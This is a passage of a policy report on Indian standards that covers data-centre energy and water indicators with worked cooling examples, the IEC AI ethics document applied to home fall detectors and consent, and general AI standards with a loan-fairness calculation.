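Lower is better for the first three. A PUE of 1 would mean that every unit of electricity reached the IT equipment.

PUE depends on where the operator meters the IT equipment. ISO/IEC allow three positions: the output of the UPS, the output of the distribution units, or the equipment itself. Suppose a site uses 13.8 GWh in total and its servers use 10 GWh, but cables and distribution units lose 0.2 GWh between the UPS and the servers. A meter at the servers gives a PUE of 1.38. A meter at the UPS counts the lost 0.2 GWh as IT energy and gives 1.35. A buyer comparing two PUE figures needs to know where each operator put the meter.

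PUE, WUE and CUE are all calculated by dividing by IT energy, whether or not the equipment does useful work. The idle servers that raised the example site's CER would also improve its PUE from 1.38 to 1.35. Server utilisation would fall, so it is a useful check on the other figures.

### Two cooling designs for one site

The 10 GWh site used to explain the CER loses 0.5 GWh in the cooled space and spends 3.0 GWh on cooling. With another 0.3 GWh of overhead, it uses 13.8 GWh and has a PUE of 1.38. For this site, the two ratios are related as follows:

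> PUE = 1.08 + 1.05 ÷ CER

In the formula PUE = 1.08 + 1.05/CER, the 1.08 covers the IT equipment, electrical losses and other overhead, and the 1.05 is the heat the cooling plant removes per unit of IT energy. Raising the CER from 3.5 to 5 lowers the PUE from 1.38 to 1.29. Even a cooling plant that used no electricity would leave the PUE at 1.08, so to go lower an operator would have to replace the UPS units or cut the other overhead.

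Suppose the operator can choose between two designs. A dry design replaces the cooling tower at the site described earlier with sealed coils and blows outdoor air over them. It uses no cooling water and has a CER of 3.5. An evaporative design has a CER of 5 but uses 18 million litres of water a year.

| In a year | Dry design | Evaporative design |
|---|---|---|
| CER | 3.5 | 5 |
| Cooling energy | 3.0 GWh | 2.1 GWh |
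| Total energy | 13.8 GWh | 12.9 GWh |
| PUE | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Cooling water | None | 18 million litres |
| WUE | 0 litres per kWh | 1.8 litres per kWh |
| Carbon dioxide | 10,030 tonnes | 9,380 tonnes |
| CUE | 1.00 kg per kWh | 0.94 kg per kWh |

The WUE is 18 million litres divided by 10 million kWh of IT energy, or 1.8 litres per kWh. The amount of water is realistic. A litre removes about 0.68 kWh of heat as it evaporates, so 18 million litres can remove about 12 GWh, close to the 12.6 GWh of heat and cooling energy that the plant must release outdoors. A real cooling tower may need more water because it must also drain some to stop salts from building up.

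If all the electricity comes from the grid, CUE is the PUE multiplied by the grid's emission factor, the carbon dioxide released per kWh. India's official source for this factor is Version 20 of the Central Electricity Authority's *CO2 Baseline Database for the Indian Power Sector* (2024), which Saur Energy's *CEA's CO2 Baseline Database* describes. The CUE figures in the table use the database's 2023–24 average of 0.727 kg per kWh, which includes renewables. If an operator runs diesel generators during power cuts, CUE also includes the emissions from that fuel.

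The authority has since issued Version 21, for 2024–25, according to Keslio's *India GHG emissions calculator*, and a current report should use it. The new version is unlikely to change the result much. Climate Analytics' *What is India's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* puts the power sector's emissions at about 0.71 kg per kWh in 2024, which would make the two CUE figures 0.98 and 0.92.

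### Water-short cities and carbon-heavy grids

The evaporative design saves 0.9 GWh of electricity and about 650 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but uses 20 litres of water for every kWh saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the site is.

In a city that is short of water, the dry design is the better choice. The 18 million litres come to about 49,000 litres a day, enough for about 365 city residents at the 135 litres each that Indian planners allow. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot, dry weather, when a city is likely to have the least to spare. An operator can buy extra renewable electricity to make up for a less efficient cooling plant, but may not be able to buy more water during a drought.

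The evaporative design is better where the grid is carbon-heavy and water is plentiful. On a grid that emitted only 0.1 kg per kWh, the same change would save 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 650, and the case for using the water would be much weaker. The evaporative design also draws less power on the hottest afternoons, which helps when air conditioners are already straining the grid.

For most Indian operators, the carbon figure does not help much in choosing between cities. India has essentially one national grid, and the Central Electricity Authority calculates a single average emission factor for it, so saving a kWh in Chennai counts as the same carbon reduction as saving one in Kolkata. The carbon argument for evaporative cooling therefore applies almost everywhere in India, but water supplies differ greatly between cities, so the decision to use it should usually depend on local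 water.

Operators left to choose for themselves will tend to pick the evaporative design even where water is scarce, because it saves 72 lakh rupees a year on electricity. Water would have to cost 400 rupees per thousand litres to cancel that saving, and piped water for Indian industry usually costs far less. An expert quoted in The Secretariat's *Cloud Ambitions, Ground Realities* warned that, in the longer term, a data centre in a water-scarce area could become a stranded asset, one that its owner can no longer use as planned, because India's water allocation puts drinking and farming ahead of industry.

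A hybrid plant combines the two designs and can run dry for most of the year, evaporating water only in the hottest hours. A site can also use treated sewage instead of drinking water. This does not change its WUE, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing where the water comes from.

The basic form of WUE leaves out the water that power stations use. India limits newer coal plants to about 3 litres per kWh, so the 0.9 GWh reduction would save at most 2.7 million litres of water at a power station. That offsets only a small part of the 18 million litres, and the saving would probably be in a different river basin.

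### Capacity, electricity and water in India

India's data centre capacity grew from 375 MW in 2020 to about 1,575 MW, according to an August 2026 government reply to Parliament reproduced by Indian Infrastructure. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 1.9 GW for 2025–26, perhaps because KPMG counted different sites. KPMG also estimates that Bengaluru, Chennai, Mumbai and the Delhi region host about 90 per cent of the capacity.

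According to the same government reply, data centre capacity is less than 1 per cent of India's installed power capacity. This is a share of capacity, not of electricity use, but a rough ceiling on the share of use can be calculated. Running 1,575 MW at full load all year would take about 13.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, thousands of GWh), less than 1 per cent of the roughly 1,800 TWh that India generates. If the 1,575 MW covers only IT equipment, a PUE of 1.5 would raise the total to nearly 21 TWh, a little over 1 per cent. Actual use is probably lower. Business Standard reported in September 2025 that the property firm CBRE put occupancy at 75 to 80 per cent, and few occupied servers run at full power all the time.

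Official projections of data centre electricity demand have risen quickly. PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32* reports the projection that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave Parliament in March 2026. By August the government was quoting a Central Electricity Authority estimate of about 17 GW for the same year, a quarter higher. The two figures are roughly nine and eleven times today's capacity. Both point to very fast growth, but a forecast that changes this much in five months is a weak basis for planning a particular substation.

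Efficiency figures are much harder to find than capacity figures. The August reply gives no average PUE or WUE for Indian sites. In Uptime Institute's surveys of operators around the world, the average PUE has been a little above 1.5 in recent years. India's heat would tend to raise its average, while its many new buildings would tend to lower it.

The nearest thing to a water benchmark is the Indian Green Building Council's target of less than 2.2 litres per kWh, reported in the Indian trade article *Smart energy management*, which also notes that India has no national policy on WUE. The evaporative design above would comfortably meet that target, even in a city short of water. At exactly the target rate, 13.8 TWh of IT energy would use about 30 billion litres of water a year. This figure only illustrates the scale, since a measured total would need meter readings that operators mostly do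 not publish.

### Who could use the indicators

The August reply is the clearest official use of the BIS indicators so far. It cites the standards for PUE, CUE, CER and WUE, along with building codes, renewable energy programmes and groundwater rules, and concludes that these measures "collectively provide a framework" for energy, carbon and water. That conclusion is generous to the standards, which give operators a way to calculate water use per kWh but set no limit on it. The reply does not set a limit either.

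The energy-efficiency rules do contain a different kind of limit. The Bureau of Energy Efficiency, which works under the power ministry, wrote the Energy Conservation Building Code of 2017 and its 2024 successor, the Energy Conservation and Sustainable Building Code. Both apply to buildings in general and include provisions relevant to data centres. The 2017 code sets minimum efficiencies for equipment such as chillers, which an inspector can check from the design. The finished site may still have a poor CER, because a compliant chiller can run for years at low load with its pumps at full speed. Requiring sites to report their measured CER and PUE each year would fill that gap, and the Energy Conservation Act already allows the government to require energy reports from large consumers it designates.

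Environmental clearance, the approval that large projects need before construction, depends mainly on floor area. Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026) reports the environment ministry's reply to Parliament on 6 August. The ministry said an AI data centre needs clearance only if it is part of a building project with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area, or of a township project that covers at least 50 hectares or has at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area. For projects that need clearance, officials consider the availability of fresh water, a water balance report and the reuse of greywater, the lightly used water from sinks and similar sources. The quoted criteria include none of the BIS indicators.

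Floor area is a poor guide to a data centre's effect on its surroundings. A thousand ordinary racks at 8 kW each draw 8 MW, while a thousand AI racks at 100 kW each draw 100 MW. The AI site needs more room for cooling and power equipment, but nowhere near twelve times as much. A compact AI site could therefore avoid a review that a larger building using far less power has to pass. A threshold in megawatts, or in litres of water a day, would be a better way to select projects for review. The Water Act of 1974 and the Air Act of 1981 still apply to sites below the floor-area threshold, and separate groundwater guidelines date from 2020, with amendments in 2023, as Construction World's *Water Consumption by Data Centres in the Country* reports.

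The central government announced a dedicated data centre policy on 14 October 2026. Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Prasada did not explain what the policy would cover or when it would appear, so there is no indicator or threshold to assess yet. The policy may resemble an earlier plan, reported by Business Standard in September 2025, under which developers would have to meet targets for PUE, added capacity and jobs to receive tax incentives.

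A tax benefit based on PUE alone could encourage operators to use more water. If the government required a PUE of 1.3 or lower, the evaporative design in the worked example would qualify at 1.29 and the dry design would fail at 1.38. An operator in Chennai would then receive the benefit for a design that evaporates 18 million litres of water a year. The government could avoid this by also limiting WUE and allowing a higher PUE where water is scarce. It would also have to specify the edition of the PUE standard and the position of the meter, or operators would choose whichever gave the lower PUE.

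On the day of the policy announcement, NITI Aayog launched a framework to help states assess proposals for new data centres. Webindia123's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* (2026) reports that, through the framework, NITI Aayog asks states to link incentives to measurable outcomes, including skills, innovation and the sustainable use of resources. The think tank's Frontier Tech Hub developed it with advice from industry and three parts of the central government, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026). Both accounts describe the framework's aims but give no metrics, so it would be unsafe to cite it as the source of a PUE or WUE limit without checking its text. The emphasis on measurable outcomes does suggest a role for the BIS methods, since a state that promised a subsidy for low water use would need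 a definition of water use that an auditor could apply.

Such conditions could matter most at state level, because the states already grant the incentives. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026), a white paper produced with the Indian think tank CEEW, found that only 5 of 15 state policies explicitly included sustainability provisions. That count is firmer evidence than the paper's consultation, in which most participants wanted a national green framework alongside the state policies. CEEW put the number consulted at 24, including operators, cloud companies, renewable energy developers and policymakers, so "most" may mean little more than a dozen people.

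Some states have begun to set conditions. Karnataka's policy for 2026 to 2031 emphasises power and water, and Kava and Karunakaran link it to both PUE and WUE in *Karnataka’s new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*. *India’s Data Centre Boom meets its Climate Reality*, a briefing from the exam coaching site Anantam IAS, reports that Gujarat's 2026 policy requires eligible projects to get at least 51 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources, and that Maharashtra has cut its own requirement from 100 per cent to 51. If the briefing is right, the renewable energy factor would be the natural way to check compliance in both states, with 0.51 as the minimum.

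The European Commission has gone further and proposed using such figures to rate larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency, as CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports. The Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) invites comments on minimum performance standards until 14 December. India could likewise make reporting compulsory first and set limits later, once officials know what Indian sites achieve.

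### Protests over power and water

The October policy announcement followed protests in several cities. Residents near a planned Amazon site outside Mumbai object to the noise and the strain on power and water. In Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, environmentalists argue that Google's $15 billion project threatens wildlife and improperly uses temple land. Both companies deny wrongdoing and call the concerns unfounded, saying their facilities use advanced technology to minimise resource use.

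The residents have a good argument about scale. A data centre with an IT load of 100 MW and a WUE of 1.8 would use about 4.3 million litres of water a day, as much as 32,000 city residents. Its WUE would beat the Green Building Council's target, but the effect on the neighbours' water supply depends on the total used. The same goes for electricity. A national share of around 1 per cent can still strain local supply when the sites cluster in four metropolitan areas and may depend on the same few substations.

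The government supports data centres partly because it regards them as a $200 billion opportunity, and it can fairly point out that they still use a small part of the country's power. It has also accepted one of the protesters' concerns. Prasada said that data centres in some countries were taking power from consumers, who then paid more for it, and that India wanted to avoid this.

Another possible answer is to build data centres elsewhere. In September the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, asked Microsoft to build future data centres near power stations instead of near the coastal stations where undersea cables land, such as those in Chennai. Business Standard's *Govt asks Microsoft to set up data centres closer to power generation* (2026) reports that his argument was about cost. This could relieve crowded city grids, but coal plants also need a lot of water, so a data centre beside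 one might compete with it for water from the same river.

Operators could settle part of the dispute by publishing their annual WUE, the total volume of water they use, its source and their use in the driest month, along with their PUE and highest power demand. Residents could check these figures, unlike the phrase "advanced technologies". Publishing them would be in the operators' own interest if the concerns are as unfounded as they say. It would also make the trade-offs harder to avoid, since switching to dry cooling would save water but use more electricity and add large, noisy fans. The BIS indicators do not cover noise, wildlife or temple land, so those objections in Visakhapatnam would remain a matter for planning and land law.

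## Applying the AI ethics document to assisted living

Active assisted living (AAL) technology ranges from simple prompts to all-day monitoring. Fall detectors use a camera, radar or wearable sensor to identify when someone is on the floor, then alert a relative or call centre. Medication reminders tell users when to take a tablet. Companion robots chat, play music or place video calls. Home monitoring systems track doors, beds and appliances and report breaks in routine, such as a kettle not switched on by noon.

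Yamada (2022), Japan's head of delegation to the committee that wrote the document, described a more intrusive product in the talk *Development of SRD 63416 “Ethical Considerations of AI”*. It detects when a person with dementia tries to leave home and may talk them into going back to bed. It is meant to change the person's behaviour when they may be losing the ability to object.

### The status of the IEC document

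IS/IEC SRD 63416:2023 comes from the IEC's systems committee on active assisted living, known as SyC AAL. The IEC set up the committee in 2015, and by 2022 India was one of its 14 participating members.

The ISO/IEC rules for technical work (2024) define a "systems reference deliverable" (SRD) as a document from a systems committee that gives guidance on using standards in the committee's field. An international standard normally goes through an enquiry ballot, open to every national member, before final approval. An SRD follows the shorter process for technical specifications, which requires only one eight-week ballot and approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A systems committee can write an international standard only in exceptional circumstances and with permission from the IEC's management board. An SRD may still contain binding clauses, and other documents can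 cite it like any IEC publication.

India's committee for assisted living, LITD 35, decided in September 2024 to circulate the AI ethics text for adoption, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' (BIS) *14th meeting of Active Assisted Living Sectional Committee, LITD 35* (2024). Comments on the consultation draft, BIS's *Ethical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), were due by 19 May 2025. The draft contained the scope and a list of related standards but not the technical text, which readers had to get from the IEC or request from BIS. A home-care nurse would have had to track down that text before commenting, so the consultation may not have reached many of the people who work with assisted-living devices.

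The draft also includes an instruction to replace "International Standard" with "Indian Standard" wherever the term refers to this document. After that change, only the letters "SRD" show that the document has a different status.

Users will also need the documents that the ethics text relies on, which are a collection of AAL use cases, as amended in 2022, and the two architecture standards that the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) established on the same day as the ethics text. India had already adopted the use cases, but BIS still listed the amendment as "under print" on 17 February 2026, and the February notice does not include the amendment.

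### What the document contains

The free preview of IEC's *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) covers the first 9 of the document's 25 pages. It gives only the table of contents headings for the rest.

| Clause | Subject | In the free preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Scope, references and definitions | Full text |
| 4 | Requirements for trustworthy AI, gathered from several frameworks | Full text |
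| 5.1 | Levels of assistance | Opening only |
| 5.2 | Changes in the condition of people receiving care | Heading only |
| 5.3 | Use cases: health and wellness, daily life at home, social interaction, mobility, chronic conditions | Headings only |
| 5.4 | "Key requirements for AI-based AAL systems" | Heading only |
| 5.5 | Technical, operational and governance considerations | Headings only |
| 6 and 7 | Related standards, ethical initiatives and national strategies | Headings only |

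The document covers only ethical considerations in developing active assisted living systems and services. The IEC presents it as a supplement to general AI principles, such as those of the World Health Organization and the OECD, and examines whether those principles are enough for people receiving care. The IEC aims to provide guidelines that developers can use as checklists.

Under Clause 4, AI should be lawful, ethical and technically dependable. The ethical requirements cover autonomy, dignity, fairness, privacy and well-being, and the technical ones cover safety, human oversight, transparency and accountability. Two requirements go further than the usual lists of principles. People must know they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and anyone harmed by an algorithm's decision should be able to seek redress.

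The document covers transparency and bias, which *Setting Standards* and other press accounts stressed, but only for assisted living. Developers must avoid unfair bias, which the IEC warns could marginalise older and disabled people. They should also explain the system's decisions in a way that suits the listener, including the person receiving care.

### Requirements or considerations?

Despite the label "guidance", Clause 4 uses "shall" in its entries on dignity, privacy and transparency, and "should" in most of the other entries.

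Even the "shall" sentences would be hard to audit, because they set no false-alarm rate, test group or deadline for explaining a decision. One requires "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". The maker of a neural-network fall detector could show the clip that triggered an alarm and the model's confidence score, but nobody could extract an unambiguous reason from the network.

The document is therefore best treated as guidance, although the title of clause 5.4 includes the word "requirements". Anyone planning to cite it in a contract should buy it and read pages 18 to 22, which contain clause 5.4, a summary of AAL-specific considerations and most of clause 5.5.

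### Who consents to the camera

For example, a firm might sell a camera-based fall detector to the family of Kamala, who is 80 and has mild memory loss. She lives with her son's family in Pune and is alone on weekdays. She walks and bathes without help, but her son manages her medication and bank account.

The IEC divides people receiving care into four levels. People at Level 0 live independently, and those at Level 1 need occasional help. Those at Level 2 need help with tasks such as cooking or managing medicines or money, and those at Level 3 need help with basic activities such as walking, bathing and dressing. Kamala is at Level 2.

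In a talk 15 months before publication, Yamada treated the two ends of this scale as fairly clear. A person at Level 0 can consent alone. At Level 3, the provider should ask both the person and a relative or another substitute decision-maker. Yamada gave no rule for the levels in between, where Kamala and probably many of a firm's customers fall.

The firm should start by assuming the decision is hers. Mild memory loss may make her forget the camera is there, but it does not mean she cannot understand what it does. An installer could show her a sample clip and ask her to explain, in her own words, who would see it and when. If she can, her consent counts, and her son's signature cannot replace it. If she cannot, the installer should try again another day before concluding she needs someone to help her decide.

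Her consent will need to be renewed because her condition will change. The firm could repeat the consent conversation every three months, and after a fall, a hospital stay or a software update that adds a feature. A card beside the camera would remind her of the conversation in between. The firm could also record now what she would want if she could no longer decide, such as whether she would accept a camera in her bedroom.

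### What relatives can see

A resident's son needs to know if she has fallen, but he does not need to watch everyday activities such as her eating lunch. By default, the monitoring app could send him an alert with the time and the room, followed by a few seconds of video that shows her as a stick figure. Live viewing would stay off unless she agreed to it. She should also be able to find out who has looked at the clips, since the IEC's privacy entry gives her, not her family, the right to control access.

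Relatives will probably ask for more information, such as how often she gets up at night or whether a neighbour visited. The same camera could report this, and it might reassure a worried son. Each of these is a new use of her data, so the firm should ask her permission again before switching it on.

The bathroom is the hardest room to monitor. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) points out that older people often fall there, but few people would accept a camera in it. The study tested an alternative, low-resolution thermal video, which records body heat and not a recognisable picture. Its results are an upper bound for the cheap heat sensors that a firm might install, because those sensors are noisier. If protecting Kamala's privacy in the bathroom makes the system more likely to miss a fall there, the firm should tell her so plainly.

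### Missed falls and false alarms

A more sensitive detector catches more falls and raises more false alarms. Because falls are rare, the false alarms soon outnumber the real ones. Residents of US nursing homes fall 1.7 times a year on average, according to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, or about once every 215 days. Kamala probably falls less often, so the share of false alarms would be higher than in the proportions below.

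The table applies that rate to 100 people over a year, during which they would have 170 falls. The three settings are hypothetical.

| Setting | Falls detected | Falls missed | False alarms per person | False alarms in total | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (90% of falls) | 153 | 17 | One every 2 days | 18,250 | 1 in 120 |
| Middle (80%) | 136 | 34 | One every 10 days | 3,650 | 1 in 28 |
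| Cautious (70%) | 119 | 51 | One every 100 days | 365 | 1 in 4 |

The sensitive setting is the safest only if Kamala's son keeps responding to its alarms. He would get one at work every other day, almost always for nothing, and might well mute the app within a month. The cautious setting would keep his attention but miss three falls in ten. With a simple first check, the firm can use a more sensitive setting. A speaker asks Kamala whether she is all right and calls her son only if she says no or does not answer.

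The accuracy figures used to sell fall detectors tend to hide the problem of false alarms. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* lists a wearable detector that caught 97.5 per cent of falls and correctly dismissed 96.5 per cent of other movements under controlled conditions. If such a detector classified one harmless fall-like movement every ten minutes over a 16-hour day, or 96 in total, it would raise more than three false alarms.

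Results from real care settings are much lower. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a proof-of-concept study, researchers monitored people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders for 267 observation days. The AI system detected 39 of 74 falls (52.7 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 40.7 to 64.4), while staff reported only 21. After an update, the system detected 23 of 34 falls and staff reported 10. The comparison is encouraging because falls often go unrecorded without a detector. However, the falls came from a small group of people who fell repeatedly, so the percentages may not hold for others.

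In the same study, 45.3 per cent of the system's alarms were for real falls, a far better proportion than any in the table, mainly because these patients fell about once every three and a half days. The figures imply 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days. If the system performed equally well for someone who fell 1.7 times a year, it would raise about 64 false alarms a year and catch roughly one fall, so about 1 alarm in 70 would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per day, which is easier to compare across sites than the share of alarms that are real.

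### Different bodies, homes and clothes

Most developers train and test their fall detectors on acted falls. *OmniFall* (2025) combined eight datasets of acted falls, one of which centres on 40 unobstructed falls by five people. It found no widely used way to measure how well a detector trained on acted falls works on real ones, so it added a test set of genuine accidents.

The thermal-video study acknowledges that the people it recorded falling were all much younger than the intended users. Six performers fell in a laboratory, and members of the research team fell in one home, where the camera captured only nine falls. The performers got up within seconds, so the model treated several falls as deliberate. Older people tend to fall more slowly and in more varied ways, often at night and beside furniture.

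*Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) describes two tests that a buyer could reasonably demand. In the first, the developers test the detector on people who were not in its training data. In the second, they train it on videos that show the whole body and test it on videos in which part of the body is hidden, as it would be if Kamala fell behind a bed.

For Kamala, the firm should add tests with saris, shawls, blankets and walking frames, in dim light, and with people of different heights, builds and skin tones. It should report each result separately, because a good average can hide a poor result for one group. Each group also needs enough staged falls. If the detector catches 9 of 10 staged falls by women in saris, its true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100.

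### The people behind the alarm

*AI in Long-Term Care* argues that an accurate fall detector is not enough to keep residents safe, because someone has to check the alert, understand it and act on it in time. Some cases are missed at each step. If the detector catches 80 per cent of falls, the home's internet connection delivers 98 per cent of the alerts, and someone responds within ten minutes to 85 per cent of those, Kamala gets prompt help after only about two in three falls.

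The firm therefore has to decide who answers when her son is in a meeting. A paid monitoring centre could check each clip first. At the middle setting, 100 homes would produce about ten alarms a day, which one person could handle alongside other work. At the sensitive setting, there would be about 50. Kamala needs to know that strangers at the centre may see the clips. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the alert should go to a neighbour with a key and then to an ambulance.

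Devices in the same home also have to work together. Yamada gave the example of a health monitor that calls a nurse while the system that prevents wandering keeps the front door locked. A fall alarm should unlock the door. If the camera loses power or its connection, the family should get a message, because otherwise they could mistake the lack of alerts for a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Switching it off

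Kamala should have a physical switch or shutter that she can use without a phone or password. But she may turn the camera off while a friend visits and forget to turn it back on. The firm could make the pause last two hours by default, with a light to show that the camera is off, and offer a longer pause on request.

Yamada's talk described a similar dilemma, in which a person with declining cognition wants to go for a walk on a cold day. The system can allow it without telling the family, or refuse for the person's safety. Yamada argued that everyone has a right to take risks, but the system must judge whether the risk is still appropriate. The answer seems easier for a fall detector. An hour without the camera leaves Kamala as safe as she was before her son bought it, so the system should never overrule her. Telling her son about every pause would discourage her from using the switch. If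 she keeps the camera off for days, the firm should ask her whether she still wants it.

### Does detection reduce harm?

*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, concluded that current evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Only one of the nine studies that counted falls showed a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. None of the four studies that examined injuries found a significant reduction.

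A later hospital study had a similar result. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* used past patient records to match patients under AI-assisted video monitoring with similar patients without it. The monitored group had 17 falls (1.02 per 1,000 patient-days), and the other group had 20 (1.29). Six of the monitored group's falls caused injuries above the study's threshold, compared with four in the other group. With so few injuries, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.4 to 12.9, so the data are consistent with either a substantial benefit or a serious harm.

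Kamala's detector could still be useful despite these findings. It reacts only once she is on the floor, so it can hardly prevent the fall. Its most likely benefit is a shorter wait for help, which counts of falls and injuries do not measure. Kamala may also have more to gain than hospital patients, who have nurses close by, because she is alone for most of the day. It is reasonable to hope so, but a firm that advertises "fewer falls" because of a detector would be claiming something that the trials have not shown.

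### What Indian conditions add

The adopted text contains nothing written for India. The Bureau of Indian Standards draft describes it as identical to the IEC document, "without deviations". LITD 35 seems to have recognised the gap. At the meeting where it chose the text for adoption, the committee set up a working group to prepare a report on the AAL ecosystem "in Indian context" and postponed a collection of Indian use cases, according to the Bureau's minutes.

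A shared home makes both detection and consent harder. Kamala may sit on the floor to pray or eat, her grandchildren may play there, and a relative may sleep on a mat. A detector trained in homes where adults rarely sit on the floor could raise an alarm every evening. The camera also records the grandchildren, a domestic worker and any visitors, and Kamala's consent does not cover them. If her son owns the flat and pays for the device, she may also find it hard to refuse in front of him, so the installer should speak to her alone for part of the visit.

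The language of the voice check affects safety as well as courtesy. If the device asks "Are you all right?" in English and Kamala answers in Marathi, a poor speech system may record no answer and call an ambulance, or interpret a cry for help as a sign that she is fine. The firm should test the voice check with older people who speak each language it supports, including those whose speech is slurred or faint.

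IS 17802, an existing Indian standard that also comes from LITD 35, is easier to enforce for the app and the switch than the ethics document. It covers the accessibility of information technology products. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, Part 1 sets requirements and Part 2 explains how to determine whether a product meets them. A buyer could ask for test results against IS 17802 and use the ethics document for questions that IS 17802 doesn't cover.

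The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 will add legal duties from May 2027. The firm will have to offer its consent request in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. That supports the case for a simple switch, but pausing a camera does not withdraw consent, and the firm must provide for both. The firm may process data without consent to respond to a medical emergency, which should cover calling an ambulance.

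The Act fits Kamala's later years less well. If a disability leaves her unable to make legally binding decisions even with support, a lawful guardian must consent for her, and the firm must check that a court or another competent authority appointed that guardian. Her son would need such an appointment too. Many families will not have one, so a firm that follows Yamada's advice and asks a relative could still lack valid consent under Indian law. The Act also bars firms from tracking children or monitoring their behaviour, with some exemptions. A camera that follows everyone in the living room could breach that rule, so the safest design would immediately discard data about anyone but Kamala.

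The government maintains that existing laws, including this Act, are sufficient for AI risks such as bias and harm to privacy. Khaitan & Co (2026) report that a parliamentary committee disagreed in March 2026 and recommended exploring a comprehensive AI law. Fall detectors illustrate the committee's concern. A data protection law can govern who sees Kamala's video, but it does not require the firm to show how many falls its product misses.

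## Choosing standards and rules for other AI systems

Organisations that use AI to screen loan applications, sort CVs or summarise court case files will get little from IS/IEC SRD 63416:2023, because its specific content concerns people receiving care. They should start with the general AI standards that India had adopted before February 2026, then check the rules for their own sector, which can be much more specific.

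### What each document does

The central standard, IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, 2023), so both a bank that buys a model and the company that built it can adopt the standard. Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

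Risk managers will find IS/ISO/IEC 23894:2023 more practical. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes it as guidance on managing risks specific to AI. IS/ISO/IEC 38507:2022 is guidance for governing bodies, such as boards of directors. Anyone drafting an ethics policy could start with IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022, a high-level overview of ethical and societal concerns.

These texts are about organisations or AI in general. For a single system, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is more useful. It has headings for the places and languages in which people will use the system, the people the system affects, possible failures and foreseeable misuse. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that organisations cannot be certified to it.

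The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has voluntary standards for fairness and robustness. Under the 2023 fairness standard, the assessor rates the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and then tests the system against them. The robustness standard focuses on AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, so it is less relevant to a lender. TEC's documents are not Indian Standards, because BIS did not establish them.

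| Document | Main use | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| IS/ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | Conformity to its requirements, leading to a certificate |
| IS/ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risks | Whether the organisation followed its own risk process |
| IS/ISO/IEC 38507 | Oversight by a board | No requirements to audit |
| IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Understanding ethical concerns | No requirements to audit |
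| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing one system's effects on people | Whether the assessment covers the recommended subjects |
| IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a model classifies cases | The data, method and calculation |
| TEC fairness standard | Testing and rating a system for bias | The test results against the chosen thresholds |
| TEC robustness standard | Testing and rating robustness | The test results |

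### A loan-screening model

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse small loans, and wants to know whether the model treats applicants from villages fairly. In one quarter, the model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from cities (60 per cent) and 210 of 500 applicants from villages (42 per cent).

The simplest fairness measure is the ratio of the two:

> Approval ratio = 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

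A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates, which statisticians call statistical parity. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, deserves investigation. The rule does not apply in India, but it gives a sense of scale. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 240 village applicants, 30 more than it did.

The gap of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 23. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would run from about 1 to 35, and the lender would have learned very little. Small branches should therefore pool data from several quarters before drawing conclusions.

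The lender cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the model is wrong about village applicants. It also needs to know who would have repaid. The next table shows the case where the lender has this information.

| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 720 | 252 |
| Approved | 600 | 210 |
| Approved and would repay | 540 | 189 |
| **Approval rate** | **60%** | **42%** |
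| **Share of good borrowers approved** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Share of approved loans repaid** | **90%** | **90%** |

The model treats the groups identically on the last two measures. Village and city applicants who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both places. The approval ratio is still 0.70 because a smaller share of the village applicants would repay.

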